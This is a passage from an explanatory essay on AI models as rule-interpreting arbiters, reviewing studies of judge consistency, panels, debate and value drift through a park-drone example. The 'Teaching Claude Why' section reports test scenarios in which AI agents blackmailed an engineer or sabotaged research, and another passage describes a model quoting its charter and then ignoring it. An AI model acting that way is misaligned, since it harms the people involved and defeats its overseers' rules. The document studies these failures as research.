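Permitting fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that it never should. Suppose 11 methods allow the drone and one bans it, which gives an entropy of 0.41 bits. If the town then permits only the method that bans it and one of the others, the split is even and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Prescribing a single method is safer, although models may still apply it differently.

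For the equality rule, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. The rule was among the five most stable of the 56 when a single model applied it under various methods, but it was also one of the two that most divided the panel of five models when they judged without a prescribed method.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged difficult conversations under all 12 methods. The software kept whichever wording produced the least disagreement and repeated the process. The researchers also trained the small model to produce such wordings directly, with a penalty for large edits. On 5,000 new conversations, the average entropy of five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. But the same model applied all 12 methods, so the test doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wordings.

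Part of the improvement also came from new wordings that required less of the replies. One rule had required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Two others changed from requiring respect for certain rights to forbidding violations of them. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote slavery, but judges could disagree about whether it discourages it. The researchers chose wordings in which most of their human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but they acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may not match what the rulemaker intended.

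### One rule among many

A judge may interpret a rule differently when it sees the rule alongside others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, it judged that the reply broke the rule, but it reported no major violations when it saw the same rule as part of a full set.

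Liao and colleagues tested six judge models on 500 scenarios, using 57 rules simplified from the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models. They asked each judge about every rule separately and then about the whole set. Breaking any one rule breaks the set, so if a violation counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0, the verdict on the set should equal the highest verdict on any single rule. The two differed in roughly 10–30% of scenarios when the set had two rules, and in 40–80% when it had all 57, depending on the model. In almost every case where they differed, the judge was more lenient when it saw the rules together.

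Some of that growth comes simply from having more rules to check. Suppose a model that checks one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation in 2% of checks. If the errors are independent, it would make at least one false report in 4% of scenarios with two rules but in 68% of those with 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The inconsistency rate would then rise even if the other rules did not affect how the model read each one. Nobody supplied right answers, so the lenient verdict on the whole set might also be the correct one.

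But arithmetic can't explain everything, because the verdicts on individual rules also changed. Depending on the model, 65–79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change between the two settings. The judges still combined their findings correctly. When they had to list a verdict on each rule before ruling on the whole set, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", where leniency does little damage. But all six judges also became less likely to report a violation of a rule against pursuing goals other than the assigned ones, which is meant to be absolute.

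A lawyer might reply that context should change what a rule means. American courts have a principle, the whole-text canon, that a text must be read as a whole. If another park rule allows deliveries to the café before 9 a.m., the ban on vehicles can't apply to the café's van at 8:30.

Liao and colleagues accept the principle but note that the law usually states such connections openly, while a judge model makes the adjustment without reporting it. When they tested a rule on its own, they included any rules it mentioned and any rules about priority, so the changes came from rules with no stated connection to it. Reading rules together should make some of them stricter, yet nearly all the changes were towards leniency. In the melatonin case, Claude named no other rule that would excuse the advice. The principle is therefore sound, but it probably justifies few of these verdicts. An arbiter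 that relies on this principle should have to name the rule that changes the reading.

One of the three fixes the researchers tried, forcing a judge to go through every rule, helped three models and made two worse. Training was more effective. They rewarded one model, Gemma-4-31B, when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched its own earlier rule-by-rule verdicts, which cut its inconsistency on new scenarios from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed the model's verdict on the whole set in 36.4% of scenarios, but changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules. Liao and colleagues say that training the rule-by-rule verdicts to match the overall verdict would have been equally valid. Although their method improves consistency, it will have made the overall verdicts too strict if the rule-by-rule verdicts were too strict.

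The third approach redrafted the rules and kept the same judge. One AI agent revised the rules while another searched for scenarios that were still ambiguous. The researchers ran this process ten times and kept the two revisions that had scored best in training. Both added rules about which rules take priority and when exemptions apply. They made 18% and 21% of new scenarios consistent, while making 4% newly inconsistent. A park could similarly add a rule that safety overrides convenience. People could then read and debate that ranking before a drone arrived, which they can't do when a judge model supplies its own.

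### The same principles in different hands

People or models applying the same carefully written rules can still reach very different judgments. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used AI models to write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so this result is weak evidence of how often models disagree in everyday use.

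Disagreements among models helped locate faults in the rules. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. All five broke it on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were most alike, and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. When five quite different answers all fail, the rules may leave no way to comply. In one case, refusing a request conflicted with an instruction to assume that users mean well, while granting it conflicted with safety rules.

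Three of the twelve models, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged compliance. Each pair of judges agreed on only 68–77% of 5,000 answers. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of the answers and o3 to 36%. These two agreed 68% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had objected at random at those rates.

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. The judge o3 approved because the course contained no falsehoods. Claude objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. The sentence about factual accuracy that both had read leaves open whether an omission counts. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined were like this one rather than mistakes. The town could use the method before putting up a sign, by having several models judge a few thousand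 imaginary objects and reading the cases where they disagreed.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this disagreement comes from differences between models. Models were given pairs of chatbot answers and asked which one a written principle favoured. When two different models both thought the principle applied, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time. Of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between models, then, about 19 would be expected from one model judging the same pair again, and about eight reflect different readings of the principle. On this evidence, switching models changes fewer verdicts than the 73% suggests, and making each model more consistent would remove much of the disagreement.

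Clifford and colleagues mainly argue that a list of principles isn't a decision rule unless it specifies how to combine them. Suppose the town's three principles are quiet, convenient picnics, and access for people who can't carry food. The first counts against the drone and the other two count in favour of it. A majority vote among the principles allows the drone, but a ranking with quiet at the top bans it. The researchers compared a majority vote with the verdict of a model given the same principles but no rule for combining them. The two agreed 73% of the time, and 78% after the researchers improved the principles. With the original principles, the model predicted people's choices slightly better than the vote did, perhaps because it filled gaps in the list with preferences of its own. Founders who give an arbiter a list of values would likewise have to supply the ranking themselves or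 accept the model's.

### Adding decided cases

Courts rarely rely on principles alone. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judging and AI alignment have the same structure, because both try to control how a powerful decision-maker will act in situations nobody has described in advance. In his simplified account, a judge starts with the written rule and looks for patterns in the precedents, earlier decisions that later judges are expected to follow. If several ways of extending the pattern fit equally well, the judge chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy. The judge then gives reasons, and the ruling becomes a precedent for the next case.

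Caputo matches two theories of law with two methods of alignment. Dworkin's theory, in which judges look for the principles that best justify the law, resembles Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticize and revise its answers according to written principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account, in which judges reason by analogy between cases, resembles case-based reasoning, in which a model compares a new situation with decided cases. Caputo proposes combining the two approaches. A judge can use principles to decide which similarities between cases matter, and use decided cases to see what the principles mean in practice.

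Each seems to make up for a weakness in the other. Sunstein points out that people can often agree on the result of a case without agreeing on the reason. One councillor may want lorries banned because they are dangerous, and another because they are loud. The ruling on lorries lets them avoid that argument, but it doesn't help an arbiter decide about a vehicle that is dangerous and silent. A recorded reason would help, and so would a ruling on a vehicle that is dangerous but not loud. The models that chose between ships faced the same problem, because their examples all fitted two motives.

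Precedents would also make an arbiter more predictable over time. The arbiter might have to choose between two defensible readings in the first drone case, but the second drone would no longer be a novel case. Caputo quotes the view that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. A language model's training data doesn't bind it in that way, although Caputo treats training data as the counterpart of precedent. The data only makes some verdicts more likely, and neither the operator nor the picnickers can look up which examples were responsible. An institution that wanted real precedents would have to put the earlier rulings in the prompt, and would have to do so for each difficult decision if it started a fresh copy of the arbiter every time, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests.

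Precedents can't remove the need for judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a delivery drone is more like a lorry or a kite. A poor first ruling would also affect every later case that resembled it. Caputo's argument rests on an analogy between the two fields rather than an experiment, so it is not yet known how much more reliably a model would rule with both principles and precedents than with either alone.

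### Teaching the reasons for a rule

A related idea is to train a model on the reasons for good behaviour as well as on examples of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing wrong, for example by blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the agent behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the agent in the examples also explained the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

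Training examples that looked nothing like the test matched the best results from imitations of it, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a human user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice; Claude was never tempted itself and took no actions. The result depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models trained with the newer methods.

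This is the best evidence so far that training on reasons carries over to new situations. But it comes from one company's models, and the instructions that made the agent explain itself also told it to be honest, follow rules and defer to people, so the explanations may account for only part of the effect. The tests also had clear right answers. A model that learns not to blackmail anyone has learned to follow a standard that almost everybody shares. Deciding whether a drone is a vehicle is a different skill, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test anything like it.

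A smaller experiment gives reason for caution about why such training works. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used only mathematics problems to teach a small model to put its final answers in a box, then tested it on other subjects. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers on those subjects. When each example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Other filler sentences helped less. The most effective sentence also stated the rule without giving a reason for it, so this result is better evidence for including the rule with the examples than for explaining its purpose.

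The same researchers came closer to testing the effect of reasons in an experiment with advice about food, pests and pets. One version of the training answers explained why animal suffering matters. Another made the same recommendations but replaced most of that explanation with ordinary practical reasons. The model trained on the explanations expressed more concern for animals on new questions, and it didn't bring animals up when asked about software. However, the score measured how much concern the answers expressed, which the explanations had taught the model to do. It doesn't show whether the model would recommend anything different.

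Baines and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Their ship charter had seven clauses. The final training examples demonstrated five of them, and the other two appeared only in the earlier training documents. On new cases, the larger model followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version never trained on the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In another version of the experiment, which replaced worked examples with trial and reward, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

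The two sets of results may be compatible. Claude's earlier training included a vast amount of human writing about honesty and blackmail, so later training on reasons could build on values it had already learned. The ship charter was fictional, and ordinary writing would not help a model predict what an unfamiliar clause required. If that is the explanation, a model could extend common values to new cases after fairly little teaching, while unusual values would need a demonstration of nearly every rule. The task would be easy for a town that wants a safe and quiet park, but much harder for a religious order with its own rules about which machines may enter the garden. The order could not demonstrate a ruling on a machine that nobody had invented.

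## Whether stronger models, longer reasoning and panels judge more consistently

Developers have already replaced many of the models in these experiments, and newer ones do better on settled law, as GPT-5 did in the car-accident case. Verdicts might therefore become more consistent as models improve. If they don't, an institution could let its arbiter reason for longer, or appoint several arbiters and count their votes. The benefit of each approach depends on whether an arbiter repeats the same mistake or makes a different one each time.

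### Bias and variance

Suppose two judges rule on the same ten cases many times, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The first judge always gets the same two cases wrong and the other eight right. The second has a 20% chance of being wrong each time it rules on a case. Statisticians call consistent error "bias" and scatter from one attempt to the next "variance".

To measure the difference, score a right verdict as 0 and a wrong one as 1. A judge that gets a case wrong with probability *p* has an average score of *p* on that case, which splits into two parts:

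*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Here *p*² is the squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance. For the first judge, *p* is 1 on two cases and 0 on the rest, so the squared bias adds up to 2 and the variance to 0. For the second judge, *p* is 0.2 on all ten cases, so the squared bias adds up to 0.4 and the variance to 1.6. The total error is 2 for both, but variance accounts for none of the first judge's error and 80% of the second's.

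Variance is much easier to reduce than bias. If the town asks the second judge about each case five times and takes the majority verdict, it gets the right answer 94% of the time. Asking the first judge five times changes nothing. Variance is also easier to notice, because anyone can check for it by repeating a question, whereas detecting bias requires knowing the right answer.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

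In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what they call error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Their main formula uses the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, but squared error, as in the example above, produced a similar pattern.

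Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. Longer runs were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. These results suggest that unusually long reasoning is more a sign of difficulty than a cause of inconsistency. If an arbiter that usually writes a page of reasoning writes ten about the drone, another run may well reach a different judgment.

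Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on the general knowledge test at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions, but a similar or larger share on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Larger models can be steadier overall even when variance makes up a larger share of their error. Suppose a small model's error on hard questions is 0.5, made up of 0.3 squared bias and 0.2 variance, and a larger model's is 0.2, with 0.05 squared bias and 0.15 variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 40% to 75%, even though the larger model has less of both. When Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a simple mathematical procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Stronger models may therefore become steadier on hard cases,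 but more slowly than they become right on average.

The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistics predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An arbiter can use this method because it can rule on the drone 32 times before anyone acts on the result, but an AI agent working in the world often can't because it can't undo its first attempt.

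For an arbiter with enough computing power, bias is probably a more serious problem than inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models improve, most of the remaining error could come from training objectives that differ from what people intended. An arbiter that learned a slightly wrong version of the council's wishes would apply that version very consistently.

Their measure can't detect this in a case with no agreed answer, because bias is the distance from a target answer. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the models' free replies varied. Thirty identical verdicts on the drone would likewise show low variance but would not measure the bias. If the council never had a view, an arbiter that splits 15 to 15 may be describing the case accurately.

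### Moral verdicts with and without reasoning

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers often measure whether models agree with one another rather than whether they are correct. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, first with written reasoning off or minimal, then with a modest amount. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model used the same weights in both modes and answered every scenario three times per mode.

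Reasoning hardly changed overall agreement, which rose from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With reasoning, Claude and Gemini changed their majority verdict on 1% of scenarios, GPT-5.5 on 6%, DeepSeek on 8% and Qwen on 9%. All five models changed the ethical theory they cited, such as utilitarianism, more often than their verdict, so reasoning seems to affect the justification more than the outcome.

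Without reasoning, the five models were unanimous on 79 scenarios and divided on 21. On the divided scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, and this rose to 6.7 with reasoning. Agreement improved on ten of the 21, worsened on four and stayed the same on seven. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models agree more on hard cases, because the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Madur also selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so some of the improvement would probably have appeared in any second round of questions. Overall agreement hardly changed, so the models must also have agreed less on the scenarios where they had been unanimous.

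Madur tested rewording on an even smaller sample of ten pairs of scenarios. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs, both with and without reasoning. Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten matching pairs to nine when they reasoned. These results are compatible with the large swings between paraphrases that Libert and his co-authors found in Claude Sonnet 4.6, because most of Madur's scenarios, unlike theirs, had an answer that all five models favoured.

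Qwen also reasoned at much greater length than Claude, averaging 2,639 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer compared with Claude's 33, which is about two sentences. Claude's steadiness is therefore weak evidence of how consistently it would judge if it reasoned at length.

### When experts are the only standard

Agreement among models doesn't show whether they agree with the people whose judgment they are supposed to follow. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with research proposals in AI safety, where no calculation can establish which of two ideas is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

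The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Other researchers would have done so an estimated 77% of the time. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so that estimate compares scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, the outside researcher agreed with the original researcher 83% of the time.

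With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of attempts, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from chance. None of the other models was distinguishable from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks. Being strong at general tasks therefore did not guarantee good judgment here, although 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

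Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, but more reasoning did not consistently help the other models. Some errors came from irrelevant features, as in the rewording studies. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

Other errors look like bias. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. A judge answering at random would get half of them right, so Fable 5 was apparently using a standard that conflicted with the experts' preferences. Asking it again would not fix that, but changing the prompt might. When Baig and colleagues removed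 the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

The human standard was less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of outside colleagues only 53% of the time. A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* argued that neither side had given a considered opinion, because the researchers had spent, by the reader's estimate, about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. Even so, the test used only the comparisons that an expert found clear, which should have been the easiest for the models too.

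Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found the opposite on a related skill. Models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate AI agent ran them. Each experiment produced a measurable result. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The models in *TasteVal* could learn from each result before planning the next experiment, whereas those in *TASTE* had to predict, without feedback, what experienced people would prefer. An arbiter ruling on the drone also has to predict without feedback, because no experiment will reveal what a dead council would have said. Rapid progress on measurable tasks is therefore weak evidence that arbiters will soon have fidelity on cases like this one.

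### What a majority adds

Asking one judge repeatedly removes only variance. A panel of different judges could also remove bias, provided that their biases differ. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The chance that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters who are each better than chance becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. The result depends on the voters being independent. If voters who are each right 80% of the time always err together, their majority is also right 80% of the time.

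Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar data sets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

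Kohli summarized the overlap as an effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, this is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. For ten people on the same items, the estimate was 5.8.

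Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 items, they were wrong 9% of the time. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, with a correlation of 0.46, and slightly lowered the majority's accuracy, to 69.2%. Madur's results hint that reasoning makes models agree more on moral dilemmas, but if so, they may be agreeing on the same mistake.

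Stronger models also don't seem to be more independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same faulty questions.

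Forecasting is closer to an arbiter's work on novel cases, because nobody knows the answer yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, three forecasters with that correlation provide about 1.2 effective votes.

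Choosing models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of *r* between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that chance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Using more accurate judges may therefore help more than using more varied ones.

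The two correlations come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which studied 15 open models. It used simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false verdicts only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared false verdicts rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

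Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. They asked two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The town could use this check by asking each model, in separate conversations, whether the rule allows the drone and whether it forbids it. But the check misses errors when models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Such errors would make up a larger share of the total in models trained to be consistent.

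*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a study of 67 models, points out that even a clever method of choosing among models' answers fails on a question that they all get wrong. Such questions turned up in open-ended mathematics and programming, but there were almost none in multiple-choice tests. The same difficult science questions produced shared failures when models had to write their own answers, but hardly any when they chose from a list. An arbiter that answers "allowed" or "not allowed" is also choosing from a list, so some member of a large panel will nearly always give the right verdict, but the town still has to know which member that is.

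### When judges see one another's answers

Developers have tried letting models discuss a case before ruling, as panels of human judges usually do. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers decide whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 programs with usable answers in every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

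Most of this convergence did not require persuasion. In a comparison on nearly the same set of programs, asking the models to look again without showing them other answers produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. Showing them verdicts without reasons produced about 92%. Even random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%, and most of the changes followed whatever majority the models saw.

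However, the discussion removed dissent that could have warned of errors. Before it, about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions had at least one dissenting judge. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu had to drop more than half of the original 600 programs because at least one model gave an unusable answer. The dropped programs were disproportionately contested, so the exact figures apply mainly to easier cases.

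Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found much the same with 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and moral judgment. Three copies of a small open model either debated or reconsidered separately for the same number of rounds. On questions with known answers, debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a simple majority vote. It also produced unanimous wrong answers more often than separate reconsideration did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. In longer debates, the three copies' votes came to count as little more than one independent vote.

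The researchers also interrupted models that were about to change their answers, before the models had written any reasoning of their own. In one model, 65% of the changes that followed a debate were already settled at that point, compared with 22% of those that followed separate reconsideration. The explanation a model then wrote often elaborated on a choice it had already made. A stored arbiter that consulted its copies could likewise write a persuasive opinion for a verdict it had adopted from them.

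Discussion can still correct mistakes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when at least one participant had the right answer, models adopted correct answers from others more often than wrong ones. Stronger models also resist a mistaken majority better. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in only 30% and 34% of cases where the majority was wrong, compared with 3.6% for a weaker version of Gemini.

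*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that several interpreters could settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. On this evidence, the institution should collect and publish their separate verdicts before letting them confer. In Shu's first round, the majority was right about 65% of the time when the judges split four to three and about 86% of the time otherwise. A town that saw only the final ruling on the drone would not know how close the first vote had been.

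## Whether an arbiter can stay the same while the world changes

Even a panel that rules well in its first year will later face things nobody had seen when it was set up. Suppose the town stores its arbiter in 2026 and next consults it in 2066. The weights are the same, so it interprets the word "vehicle" as it did before, but it has no information about the intervening forty years, including the company that flies the drone and the traffic laws that now apply to the drone.

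The town could instead keep training the arbiter on new text. Its knowledge would stay current, but each round would adjust the same weights that produce its reading of the rule. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that designers might one day build a mind whose goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, so that new facts can't alter them. Human values seem to depend on many heuristics and intuitions, which experience can change, and language models look more like people than like such a mind. In the experiment with trading ships, a few contrary examples outweighed most of what the models had learned earlier. An arbiter that goes on learning is therefore in realistic danger of drift, a change in its standards that its founders did not intend.

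### Starting from a fresh copy

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes a way to give an arbiter current knowledge without further training. The institution never alters the stored mind. When an unclear case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy and briefs it. The copy can't have drifted during earlier cases, because it took part in none, so only the briefing can mislead it.

To guard against that, the institution starts several copies and gives each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies can advise on what further copies should hear, and then discuss the case. This would be too slow for everyday decisions, so other AI systems would handle those by doing what they expect the full procedure to recommend.

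The town clerk could write two accurate briefings about the drone. In one, the clerk explains that the drone weighs four kilograms, lowers its parcel on a cord without touching the grass, and is legally an aircraft. In the other, the clerk explains that the company used to make these deliveries by van, that its drones now follow fixed routes across the park, and that sixty of them pass over the picnic tables on a summer Sunday. Two copies of the arbiter, each given a different briefing, could reasonably reach opposite rulings, the first allowing the drone and the second banning it, even though neither copy has changed.

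If the town uses only one briefing, the clerk who chooses it may be choosing the verdict. The founders stored a mind so that later officials couldn't substitute their own views, and relying on a single briefing gives much of that power back to them. This can happen even with an honest clerk, because any summary of forty years leaves out nearly everything.

Using many copies reveals this problem but doesn't necessarily solve it. If each copy follows the emphasis of its briefing, the majority vote depends on the mix of briefings. When seven of ten briefings stress flight, the copies vote 7–3 to allow the drone, and when seven stress traffic, they vote 7–3 to ban it.

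The town could have the company and the picnickers each write a briefing, as opposing sides do in court. Every copy would read both, with half reading the company's first and half the picnickers' first. This seems better than leaving the choice to a clerk, but both sides might leave out something that matters only to other people, such as whether the drone films the neighbouring gardens. The copies could ask questions, but because their knowledge stops in 2026, they may not know what to ask.

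Briefings can also sway today's models through irrelevant facts, which is a worse reason to change a judgment than a change of emphasis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave judge models short packets of facts about the research proposals they were scoring. Irrelevant facts in the same format moved the Qwen models' scores as much as relevant ones did.

### Telling drift from learning

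If a well-informed copy disagrees with the original, it may have drifted, or it may have learned something important. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three reasons to suspect drift. One is that the copy's wishes contradict values the founders stated clearly enough for any sensible listener to notice the conflict. An arbiter that let lorries race across the lawn would fail this check. The check helps little with the drone, because the founders said nothing clear about it.

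Another warning sign is that a less-informed copy of the arbiter rejects the verdict. The institution gives that copy a short but faithful summary of what the better-informed copy wants or how it reasoned. If the less-informed copy is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken, drift is likely. Other AI systems could search for summaries that provoke this reaction. The check could catch an arbiter that reached an outrageous position through many small steps that each seemed reasonable.

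But a good verdict can also seem outrageous to a copy that lacks the facts. A copy from 2026 might reject a ruling that two-tonne machines may now cross the lawn while children play, if it hasn't been told that the machines float silently and can't hit anyone. Adding those facts makes the summary fairer, but it also makes the 2026 copy more like the one under suspicion. Whoever decides when the summary is fair has the same power as the clerk.

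The last sign is that the verdict depends on something the arbiter itself considers irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. If copies allow the drone when they read about flight first and ban it when they read about traffic first, the founders' values did not decide the matter. An examiner can check this without knowing the right answer. Many current models would fail, like those whose judgments shifted with the order of two research proposals. But the check can't show which verdict the founders would have wanted, and it misses any shift in standards that all the copies share.

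### What caution costs

If the copies can't agree, an institution that fears drift can choose an option that is worse than the best one but certainly not catastrophic. The town could ban the drone until people have had time to think. This might delay somebody's insulin, and a policy of banning whatever is doubtful would eventually keep out many useful inventions. Such a policy also assumes the arbiter can recognize a catastrophe. Holding back a parcel for a week is clearly tolerable, but denying millions of copies of an AI system the vote might be a sensible precaution or a great injustice, and the arbiter's copies may have disagreed about exactly that.

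An institution can also avoid the argument or piece of information that divides the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests designing weak AI systems to recognize it and keep it away from the others. The institution would then miss any truth in the argument, which may have divided the copies because it was misleading or because it exposed a real contradiction in the founders' values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that even incoherent values could stay stable if the institution prevented progress in philosophy.

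The most extreme option is to stop the world from changing, for example by preventing the invention of delivery drones so that the arbiter never has to rule on them. The three writers don't think technology alone is very likely to cause drift, so halting technological progress would mainly spare the arbiter from unclear cases. The institution would lose the benefits of every later invention, perhaps including the ability to leave Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. It would also need power over everyone else who might invent something, and no town has that power.

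### When the concepts behind a rule disappear

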